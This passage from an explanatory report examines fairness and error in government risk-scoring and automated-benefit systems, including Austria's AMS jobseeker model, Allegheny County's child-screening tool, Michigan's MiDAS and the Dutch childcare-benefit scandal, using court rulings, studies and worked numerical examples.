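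Critics objected most to the use of sex and citizenship. In the main published model, being a woman or a citizen of a country outside the EU lowered the predicted chance of work. Care duties counted only for women. In the version for young adults, being a woman raised the score by 0.20 on the model's internal scale, while care duties lowered it by 1.05. A young mother would therefore score 0.85 lower than an otherwise identical young father.

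The agency defended the model as a description of the labour market as it was. If employers are less willing to hire mothers, an accurate forecast will reflect that. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it does not justify using the forecast to assign people to tiers, because a person's difficulty in finding work does not show how much they would gain from a training course. A lower score could help or harm, depending on the tier it led to. A woman whose short-term chance of finding work fell from 70% to 64% would move into the middle tier and get more support, while one whose long-term chance fell from 27% to 23% would move into the bottom tier and might lose a costly course.

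Denying support to people predicted to have poor prospects could make the prediction come true. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists this among the risks that critics identified, along with advisers relying too heavily on the score and having too little training in how to overrule it.

### Five years in the Austrian courts

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the agency could show a suitable legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

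Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set that judgment aside. It relied on a new ruling about credit scores, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what a person later decides. EU data protection law generally prohibits such decisions without a specific legal basis. Giving an adviser the final say was therefore not enough to make the Austrian system lawful, and the lower court had to establish how much the score would influence advisers.

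According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the lower court again ruled for the agency on 1 September 2025. The judges found that advisers interviewed every jobseeker, were trained to make their own assessments and could change the result. PPC Land adds that the software could not reverse advisers' changes and that offices monitored how often advisers made them.

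The court victory came too late to save the system. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had forced the agency to delete its data and lose most of its investment of about €2.5 million. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system.

The ruling concerned data protection, so it does not settle whether the model was fair to women or migrants. It rested largely on the agency's instructions and safeguards, because compulsory use never began. Doctors also had the final say at the American hospital that used the cost-based score, but their decisions barely changed the programme's racial make-up.

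### Testing the model on young jobseekers

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the Austrian model against real jobseekers' outcomes. They rebuilt the version for young adults from the agency's published coefficients, which simplify the full system. They applied it to data on 678 people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014, and reported results for the 30% reserved for testing. The agency did not place people this young in the bottom tier, so the model only had to separate the top tier from the middle one.

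The model classified 67% of people correctly. This is a poor result, because about two thirds of the group did not find work within the short-term limit, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been right about as often. Half of the people the model put in the top tier did not find work, and it identified only 15% of the people who found work.

The model also exaggerated a real difference between the sexes. The study's results imply that 39% of the women and 30% of the men found work, but that the model put about 21% of the women and only 2% of the men in the top tier. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in the top tier was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. These women would have received less support because the model overestimated their chances of finding work, which is the opposite of what critics of the main model had feared.

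The size of this gap is very uncertain because the test group had only about 200 people, and the model put roughly 19 of them in the top tier. Some people in the study had received support from caseworkers, which may have affected whether they found work. The results do not show how the main model would have treated older women or foreign citizens, but they are a good reason to test each version of a model separately, because the same characteristic can raise scores in one version and lower them in another.

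### A questionnaire for homeless people

Many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. It uses fixed questions and points rather than a model trained on past records. An interviewer asks about topics such as time spent homeless, emergency hospital visits, violence, illness and drug use, and adds up the points. In a widely used version for single adults, the maximum score was 17, and a score of 8 or more suggested that the person needed long-term housing with support.

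Black people have tended to score lower than white people on the questionnaire, according to a critical appraisal by the social work researcher Courtney Cronley. Moon and Guha (2026) cite the appraisal in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* as evidence that such categories can marginalise particular groups. The news organisation The Markup analysed years of scores from Los Angeles and reported in 2023 that Black and Latino people had received lower priority than white people.

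One possible reason is that the score depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. Suppose Ruth and Mia have both been assaulted and have untreated depression. Ruth reports both and scores 9. Mia fears the authorities will take her children away, so she denies both and scores 7. The city will rank Ruth higher although their needs are the same. Questions about hospital visits and diagnoses can also understate the needs of people who struggle to get medical care, as spending did in the hospital score.

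A difference in average scores does not prove that the questionnaire is biased, since average needs may differ between groups. A stronger test would check whether people with the same score in different groups have similar rates of an outcome the interview did not measure, such as later hospital admission or death.

The Los Angeles homelessness authority worked with university researchers to redesign the tool. They linked people's answers to public service records to find out which questions predicted serious harm, and reconsidered the wording of sensitive questions. Better questions could make the order in which people are housed fairer, but would not increase the supply of homes. It is unclear how much the redesign has changed who gets housing.

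### Ranking when places run short

Moon and Guha argue that ranking can itself produce large inequalities between groups when resources are scarce, even if an agency treats everyone in the same category alike. In their model of strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next. If places run out partway through a category, everyone in it has the same chance:

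chance = (places − people in higher categories) / people in this category

Suppose two groups of 1,000 homeless people take a questionnaire. In Group X, 100 people score high, 400 medium and 500 low. In Group Y, 50 score high, 450 medium and 500 low. The table shows how many people in each group get a home as the number of homes rises.

| Homes | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Gap in percentage points | X's rate divided by Y's |
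|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 (5%) | 25 (2.5%) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 5 | 2.0 |
| 490 | 260 (26%) | 230 (23%) | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 0 | 1.0 |

With 75 homes, a member of Group X is twice as likely to get a home as a member of Group Y, though an official might find the gap of 2.5 percentage points acceptable. Moon and Guha think people waiting for help are more likely to notice the ratio than the gap. Their example uses shelter data from a large North American city and assumes that families always come before single adults. If there were homes for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get one. Refugees' chances would be 26% higher, although the gap is about one percentage point.

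In the table, cutting the number of homes from 150 to 75 leaves the ratio at 2, because the agency is still choosing within the highest category. Moon and Guha also say that relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, but this happens only if one group has almost nobody in that category. The questionnaire's accuracy is therefore especially important at the top of the scale. If an interviewer wrongly gives someone a medium score instead of a high one, that person still gets a home when there are 1,000 but not when there are 150.

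An agency could instead reserve a share of places for each category. In the shelter example, giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% would halve refugees' advantage to 13%. But some people in a lower category would then get homes before everyone in the higher one had been housed. That is hard to defend if the ranking measures need well, but easier if the ranking is unreliable.

Barcelona's records allow a rough test of the argument because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% in 2017 to about 9% in 2022, perhaps because applications grew faster than vacancies. If there were equal numbers of men and women in both years, women's shortlisting rate rose from about 69% of men's to about 87%. The relative gap therefore narrowed as places became scarcer, whereas under strict ranking it would be expected to widen or stay the same. But analysts ran a new search for each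 vacancy instead of using a single ranked list, and the mix of jobs and candidates may have changed over the five years, so other changes could have outweighed any effect of scarcity.

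## Child-protection screening, where methods disagree

In child protection, a risk score that is too high may lead an investigator to question parents who have done nothing wrong, and one that is too low may leave a child in danger. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first automated score of this kind, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. A prominent critic described the tool as a way of profiling the poor, while a study co-written by its developers found that it narrowed the gap between Black and white families. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the tool with different alternatives.

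### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, police officers, relatives and neighbours report concerns about children to a hotline. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. For all other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. These other reports made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), and the tool plays a part in the decision only for them.

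The screener reviews the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. The tool draws on a county database that links 21 sources, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The model uses records about the children, their parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrators, but it does not use race.

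The first version predicted both whether each child would be reported to the hotline again and whether the child would be placed in foster care. The current version predicts only whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score of any child in the household.

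If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county will then investigate unless a supervisor agrees not to. Since late 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended against investigating some low-scoring families with older children, but the screener can ignore it without a supervisor's approval. For other families, the tool makes no recommendation. Investigators who later visit a family do not see its score.

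In 2018 Alexandra Chouldechova, who had earlier proved that common fairness measures conflict, joined the tool's developers in describing how they had built it, validated it and checked it for fairness. They warned that biased data made such a model hard to evaluate. A 2019 county report put the tool's accuracy at 0.72 on a measure called AUC. This means that, given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the tool would rate the first as higher risk 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

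### The case that it profiles poor families

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined the Allegheny tool and other systems, including Indiana's automated benefits system. She argued that the Allegheny tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's database records families' use of public services, but not the same kinds of help when families pay for them privately.

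Suppose Nina and Olga have both been treated for alcohol addiction, Nina at a publicly funded clinic and Olga at a private one. If a neighbour reports each of them for leaving a child alone, the tool can take Nina's treatment into account but not Olga's. Nina may get the higher score even though their histories are the same.

Eubanks also objected to the outcomes the tool predicts, which are reports and removals. Neither measures maltreatment directly, because a report records someone's suspicion and a removal records a decision by officials and a judge. If people report poor families more readily, or officials remove their children more readily, a model trained on those outcomes will rate poor families as riskier. Each new investigation also adds to a family's file, which can raise its next score.

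This concern is plausible because some of the allegations describe problems that a lack of money can cause. Of the reports left to screeners' discretion, 29% alleged inadequate physical care and 11% alleged homelessness or inadequate housing.

A link between poverty and the score does not prove that the score is wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty increases maltreatment itself, not just the number of reports. A high score for a poor family may reflect greater danger to the child, closer official attention or both. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of harm that does not depend on the agency's own decisions.

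*AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool predicts a long-term outcome, while child-welfare workers focus on whether a child is safe now. A family with a long file may get a high score even when the new allegation is trivial, and the score may be low when a child is in immediate danger but the family has no file.

### The county's defence

The county replied to Eubanks in January 2018 and to a critical Associated Press investigation in May 2022. Its main argument is that its tool should be compared with other ways of screening calls, not with a perfect system. Its review of the evidence, Allegheny County DHS (2024), notes that about two thirds of American states use a version of the same manual risk assessment tool, and most of the others have developed structured checklists.

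Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners relied on their own judgement. They could look up a family's records, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh the records and could not check whether they had read them. They rarely learned what happened to a child after their decision, so they had little chance to improve. In an article carried by NCJA, a criminal justice association, Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, said workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

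The earlier process was also unequal. Screeners investigated reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports involving white children. Among reports with similar allegations, similar families and the same retrospectively calculated risk score, the gap was 6.4 points.

An ethical review for the county found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. An independent evaluation in 2019 found that accuracy had improved for children the county investigated but might have fallen slightly for those it did not, according to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

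The county is right that someone must screen the calls and that abandoning the tool would not remove bias. But a tool can improve on the old process and still treat poor families unfairly. A more consistent way of choosing which families to investigate would not satisfy critics who think the county investigates too many poor families.

### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault let researchers test whether screeners simply followed the tool's scores. For part of the tool's first years in use, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score screeners saw sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the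 tool was introduced.

Screeners did respond to the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of all reports, but it investigated 71% of those whose correct score called for a high-risk notice, up from 58% before the tool.

They also departed from the displayed score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases with a high-risk notice, but 57% of those where the notice was displayed by mistake. The pattern for scores that were too high was weaker below the top of the scale.

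The correct score is still only the model's estimate, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. Caseworkers' later decisions provide some support for the screeners' choices. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for services more than half the time when the displayed score was too low, and 15% of the time otherwise.

Screeners could make these corrections because they still had the call and the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and their successors may rely on it more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had worked without the tool did. Human review was less effective for the cost-based hospital score, where doctors corrected little of the bias.

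### The score without its users

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the scores automatically. They combined records of past decisions with interviews and observation of workers. Shortly before publication, the county told them that the data contained errors, including duplicate identities for some children, and sent a corrected set.

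The table shows the corrected results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The simulation assumes that the county would have investigated every child with a high score and nobody else.

| How the county chose | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
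| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| High scores alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The simulated rule's higher investigation rate does not explain its wider gap. Investigating more people can widen a gap by itself, and the rule would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children, compared with 47% in practice. But a stricter rule, investigating only children with the mandatory flag, would have covered about 27% of them and still had a gap of 11.7 points, compared with the workers' 7.1.

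The corrected data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the score alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the second, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result established which was better, partly because an investigation can change whether a child enters foster care. Their finding about racial gaps still held in the corrected data.

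Workers reduced the racial gap partly by discounting old records. One looked at parents' criminal and medical histories only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Workers did this even though they had been told little about how the tool worked, according to research summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which also found that screeners thought the tool unreliable and made a game of guessing its behaviour.

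### Black and white families before and after 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended the score to make decisions alone. They compared screeners' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 percentage points, or 31%. Among reports with the highest scores, it narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65%.

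The high-risk notice probably explains much of this. Before the tool, screeners investigated high-scoring reports about Black children more often than equally high-scoring reports about white children. The notice made investigation the default for both. There were also fewer screeners whose racial gap was far from the average.

A before-and-after comparison may reflect changes other than the tool. For removals from home, the researchers could partly account for such changes by using abuse reports as a control group, because the county investigated all of them both before and after 2016. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half its earlier size. The estimate is imprecise and was significant only at the 10% level. No such control group was possible for investigation decisions.

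The study found no sign that screeners narrowed the gap by ignoring real danger. The share of all reports that screeners rejected, but where the child was removed from home within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. The share of all reports that led to an investigation substantiating no allegation fell from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white children.

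These figures rely on the agency's own judgements about substantiation and removal, so they cannot be used to rebut Eubanks's objection to those judgements. The overall gap in investigations also widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues also show a slightly smaller gap after the tool was introduced.

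### Design choices and legal scrutiny

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recounts an analysis by Gerchick and colleagues (2023) of a tool's design, which studies of outcomes can make look purely technical. They argued that the design contains value judgements that others might reject. The developers could defend using records from public programmes because the records improve predictions. Gerchick and colleagues replied that putting accuracy first is itself a choice, especially when using those records may bring poor families more scrutiny instead of more support.

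Using the household's highest score also has social consequences, because it makes high scores more likely for large families, and reports involving Black children tend to list more children. If every child had a 10% chance of a score above 17, and siblings' scores were independent, a household with one child would have a 10% chance of a high-risk notice and a household with three would have a 27% chance. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real effect is smaller. The county could defend the rule as a way to avoid missing the child at greatest risk, but using an average would treat large families differently.

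In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities. The concern was that the tool uses information about disability, which can come from records of publicly funded mental health treatment. It is unclear whether the inquiry led to any finding. Families can do little to pursue such a complaint themselves because they cannot learn their scores, according to the Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

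The county's website still describes the tool as part of its screening process. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have also adopted decision aids. But Oregon stopped using an algorithm after critics warned that it might disproportionately affect Black families, and California's social services department abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial equity.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

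The best evidence on whether such a score protects children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which tested a similar tool on 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. When someone first reported a household during the trial, a computer randomly assigned whether the screening team would see the household's scores. The same assignment applied to any later reports about that household.

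The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, mostly from the family's previous contact with child protection. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or details of the new allegation. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and made the final decision. Unlike Allegheny's tool, this one never made investigation the default. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

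Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records, which the child-protection agency did not produce. Children in the control group averaged 0.166 injury-related hospital visits during the follow-up. Access to the tool reduced this by 0.034, or 21% (P = 0.068), though this result alone does not rule out chance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (P = 0.046), and all six kinds fell.

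Teams achieved this while still investigating about 30% of reports, and they did not simply choose those with the highest scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits related to harm than those the control group decided not to investigate, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit. The discussion notes suggest this happened because teams already had a summary of the family's past and wrote more about who had custody, the other children in the home and what had recently changed. The benefit was mostly in complicated cases.

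The racial results are much less certain because the sample included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than others, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. Some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 Black children. Gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills withdrew a highly significant combined result reported in an earlier draft after finding a problem with the statistical software's calculation.

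The trial is still the strongest reason to think that a score can help, since random assignment rules out most other explanations. But it covered one mostly white county where teams make the decisions, and it was part of a research programme led by the developers of the Allegheny tool. Its results do not show that Allegheny's version, which has a different default and allows more individual discretion, reduces injuries.

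### How a biased-looking score can narrow a gap

Cheng and colleagues found that decisions were less unequal when workers used the score than they would have been if the score alone had decided. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that they were also less unequal than when workers decided without the score. Both can be true. Suppose the hotline receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white children, and the tool gives high scores to 70 of the Black children and 50 of the white children.

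| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 42 of 70 high-scoring, 12 of 30 others: 54 | 25 of 50 high-scoring, 15 of 50 others: 40 | 14 |
| Workers with the score | 42 of 70 high-scoring, 9 of 30 others: 51 | 30 of 50 high-scoring, 15 of 50 others: 45 | 6 |
| Score alone | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Without the score, workers investigate Black children more often than white children with the same level of risk. With it, they investigate 60% of high-scoring children and 30% of the others, whatever their race, and the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children falls from 14 percentage points to 6. If the county followed the score automatically, the gap would be 20 points, because a larger share of Black children have high scores. The tool therefore appears to reduce inequality if we compare workers' decisions with and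 without the score, but the workers appear to reduce it if we compare their decisions using the score with automatic ones.

The remaining six-point gap comes entirely from the difference in scores. Whether it is fair depends on whether high-scoring children are in more danger or merely have longer files. Eubanks raises this question, which cannot be answered by comparing investigation rates.

In the Colorado control group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, and Grimon and Mills found a consistent pattern across racial, sex and income groups. The score therefore contained information about harm, not just about the agency's past attention. But poor families may also use emergency departments more for other reasons, and a score can predict harm within every group while still overstating it for one. Nobody has used the trial to show that poor and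 better-off children with the same score face the same danger.

The studies also measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether screeners noticed wrong scores, and found that they often did. But a correctly calculated score could still be unfair to poor families, and screeners might miss this because a pattern running through every file could be harder to notice than a missing file.

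### A national model that scored millions of children

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the auditing organisation Eticas disclosed findings from a confidential audit of an unnamed Latin American government's child-risk model. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables and produced monthly lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas. The offices were meant to find children whose rights were at risk and offer support.

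The developers had tried training the model to predict five different outcomes. They chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families because the model predicted it best, not because it was closest to the harm they wanted to prevent. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme because it has no room, a judge decides against it or nobody reports them. The model therefore tended to flag children who resembled the agency's past cases.

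Its AUC was 0.94, higher than Allegheny's 0.72, but at the threshold for an alert it detected only 73% of the children later separated from their families. Both results are possible because separation was rare, at about 3 in 1,000 children, and a model can achieve a high AUC by correctly ranking the many children at little risk.

Applied to all 3.9 million children, those rates imply about 11,700 separations. Alerts for the top 5% would cover 195,000 children. They would catch about 8,500 of the children later separated and miss about 3,200. Only about 4% of the alerts would concern a child who was later separated. That might be acceptable if an alert led to an offer of help, since many of the other children could benefit too. It would be much harder to justify if an alert led to an intrusive investigation.

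Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. It rated children who were citizens high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, perhaps because many migrants lacked the identity number that linked their records. Poor data can therefore lead to more scrutiny of one vulnerable group while causing another to be overlooked for help. The model also predicted higher risks for Indigenous children than for others, even though its developers had left out Indigenous status.

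The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, although its training data included neither group. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020 and recommended telling caseworkers what the model really predicted and how many children it missed. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government made any of the changes.

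## Interviews, inquiries and court cases on automated benefits

People uncovered some of the worst documented failures of automated benefits without testing a model. Claimants described what had happened to them, and judges and public inquiries then obtained documents that showed why. Agencies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia wrongly cut off payments to people who needed them or demanded money that people did not owe. Many of these decisions came from fixed rules rather than scores learned from data, and claimants usually had to prove the agency wrong.

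### Missing papers in Indiana

In 2006 Indiana signed a contract with IBM to automate and privatise decisions about who qualified for welfare, including food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Eubanks, the critic of Allegheny County's screening tool, explained in the NPR interview *'Automating Inequality'* that the state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres.

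Many of the wrong decisions came from a rule that let the state refuse benefits for "failure to cooperate" if an application lacked a signature or a document, or if the applicant missed an appointment. A caseworker who knew the family might have phoned to ask for the missing page, but under the new arrangement nobody was responsible for a particular family.

In the autumn of 2008, Omega Young received a letter telling her to renew her Medicaid. She had ovarian cancer, and she called the local office to say that she was in hospital and could not keep the appointment. The state cut off her benefits anyway. According to Eubanks, Young could no longer afford her medicines or her rent, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009. The next day she won her appeal, and the state restored her benefits.

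Indiana issued a million benefit denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Some of the extra denials may have been correct, because a recession began during those years and probably brought in more applications. Some people may also have been denied more than once. Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality* reports that the rate at which Indiana wrongly denied benefits to eligible people tripled, which is better evidence that the system itself was at fault. The state later ended the contract, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

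### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the weekly earnings reported by claimants with the quarterly totals reported by employers. The software could spread an employer's total evenly over the quarter, so someone who had worked for five weeks and then lost the job seemed to have earned money in every week of unemployment.

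When the figures did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive a fraud finding without any staff member reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12% interest. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

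The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings the software had made without human involvement, and found that about 93% were wrong. The state wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people in total, including those in cases where staff had played some part. The 93% is the share of accusations that were false, not the false positive rate.

Claimants sued Michigan for taking their money without a fair hearing. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year.

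### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. It pays in advance, relying on what parents report, and checks their claims later, so an honest mistake can grow into a large debt. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). From 2011, the tax office focused more on fighting fraud, partly for political reasons. Pressure to fight fraud increased after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

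The harshest part of the policy was an all-or-nothing repayment rule. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves, and the tax office interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any of the benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state pays 80% and she pays the rest, but she has receipts for only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. If the tax office recognised the €9,900 she can account for, she would be entitled to €7,920 and would repay €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay the full €8,000. After several years of such claims, a family could owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and then refused them an affordable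 repayment plan.

Officials found some of these parents without using a risk score. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to investigate organised abuse, whose targets included childminding agencies. In one case officials stopped payments to more than 200 parents because they suspected the agency the parents used. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the tax office's approach had been disproportionately harsh.

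### What the Dutch risk model did

The tax office also used a risk score to decide which claims staff should check by hand. The model, in use since 2013, learned from past cases and combined dozens of characteristics, including the number of children in the family. One input recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch, in combination with other characteristics, raised the chance of a manual check, according to the data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The tax office added this input because of what officials had found in earlier checks, which creates the same risk of selective labels as in Rotterdam's fraud model.

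The authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities long after it stopped needing them. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, it had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an input to the risk model. It had also searched for claimants' nationalities when investigating organised fraud. The authority ruled that the model and the fraud investigations had discriminated, because no objective reason justified treating people differently by nationality. It fined the minister €2.75 million. The minister accepted the findings and said this use of nationality in the model should never have happened.

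Press reports tended to merge the findings about the model with those about the fraud investigations. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax office still had more than 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. But the model counted people as non-Dutch only if they had no Dutch nationality, so this input did not single out Dutch citizens with a second nationality. Their second nationality was more likely to matter in the fraud investigations, where officials routinely asked for it.

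A hypothetical example separates the model's effect from the law's. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch parents both make small mistakes in 10% of their claims, but the model leads officials to check twice as many non-Dutch claims as Dutch ones. Each mistake is like the missing €100 of receipts above.

| | Dutch parents | Non-Dutch parents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims checked | 50 | 100 |
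| Mistakes found | 5 | 10 |
| Total repayment under a proportionate rule | €400 | €800 |
| Total repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €40,000 | €80,000 |

Removing nationality from the model could make the two columns equal, but families who made a small mistake would still have to repay €8,000 each. A proportionate rule would reduce the repayments by 99% while still leaving non-Dutch parents with twice as many checks. The model helped determine who was checked, and the law and its interpretation determined how much families had to repay for a mistake.

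Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on the model, which it describes as scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Amnesty's summary of the report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), says that tens of thousands of parents, mostly with low incomes, were falsely accused "as a result" of the algorithm's design. This gives the model too much blame. The model's use of nationality is well documented, but the separate fraud investigations also led officials to innocent families, and it is unclear how many victims the model selected.

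Some officials at the Dutch tax office discriminated without using a model. The office kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, much of it inaccurate, and was fined a further €3.7 million for it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

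### The government's fall and the slow repayment

The authority's inquiry shows why the power to demand documents matters, since an outside audit could hardly have uncovered as much. After a tip-off in 2017, the authority asked the tax office about nationality and was told that the office had no data on Dutch claimants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The authority then visited the offices, questioned current and former staff and inspected the computer systems.

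*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, although Mark Rutte later returned as prime minister. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, covered fraud policy more widely and warned that the state could do the same thing again.

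The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. To show these losses, families have had to reconstruct what happened to them years earlier, often from files that the tax office held. By 2025 roughly 70,000 parents had applied and the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses.

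### Why the SyRI ruling rested on privacy

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that linked records from different public bodies to look for welfare and tax fraud. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) use the legislation and its history to reconstruct how the system worked. Public bodies that wanted to run a project first agreed on a risk model with the welfare ministry. They sent their data to a central bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes and compared each record with the model's indicators. The bureau then restored the identities of people whose records looked suspicious and passed those records to the ministry for further analysis.

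The law allowed these projects to use 17 broad categories of data. The government gave only a few examples of what might count as suspicious, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year or ownership of several garages and vehicles. It kept the models and the analysis method secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise avoid detection. It did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk.

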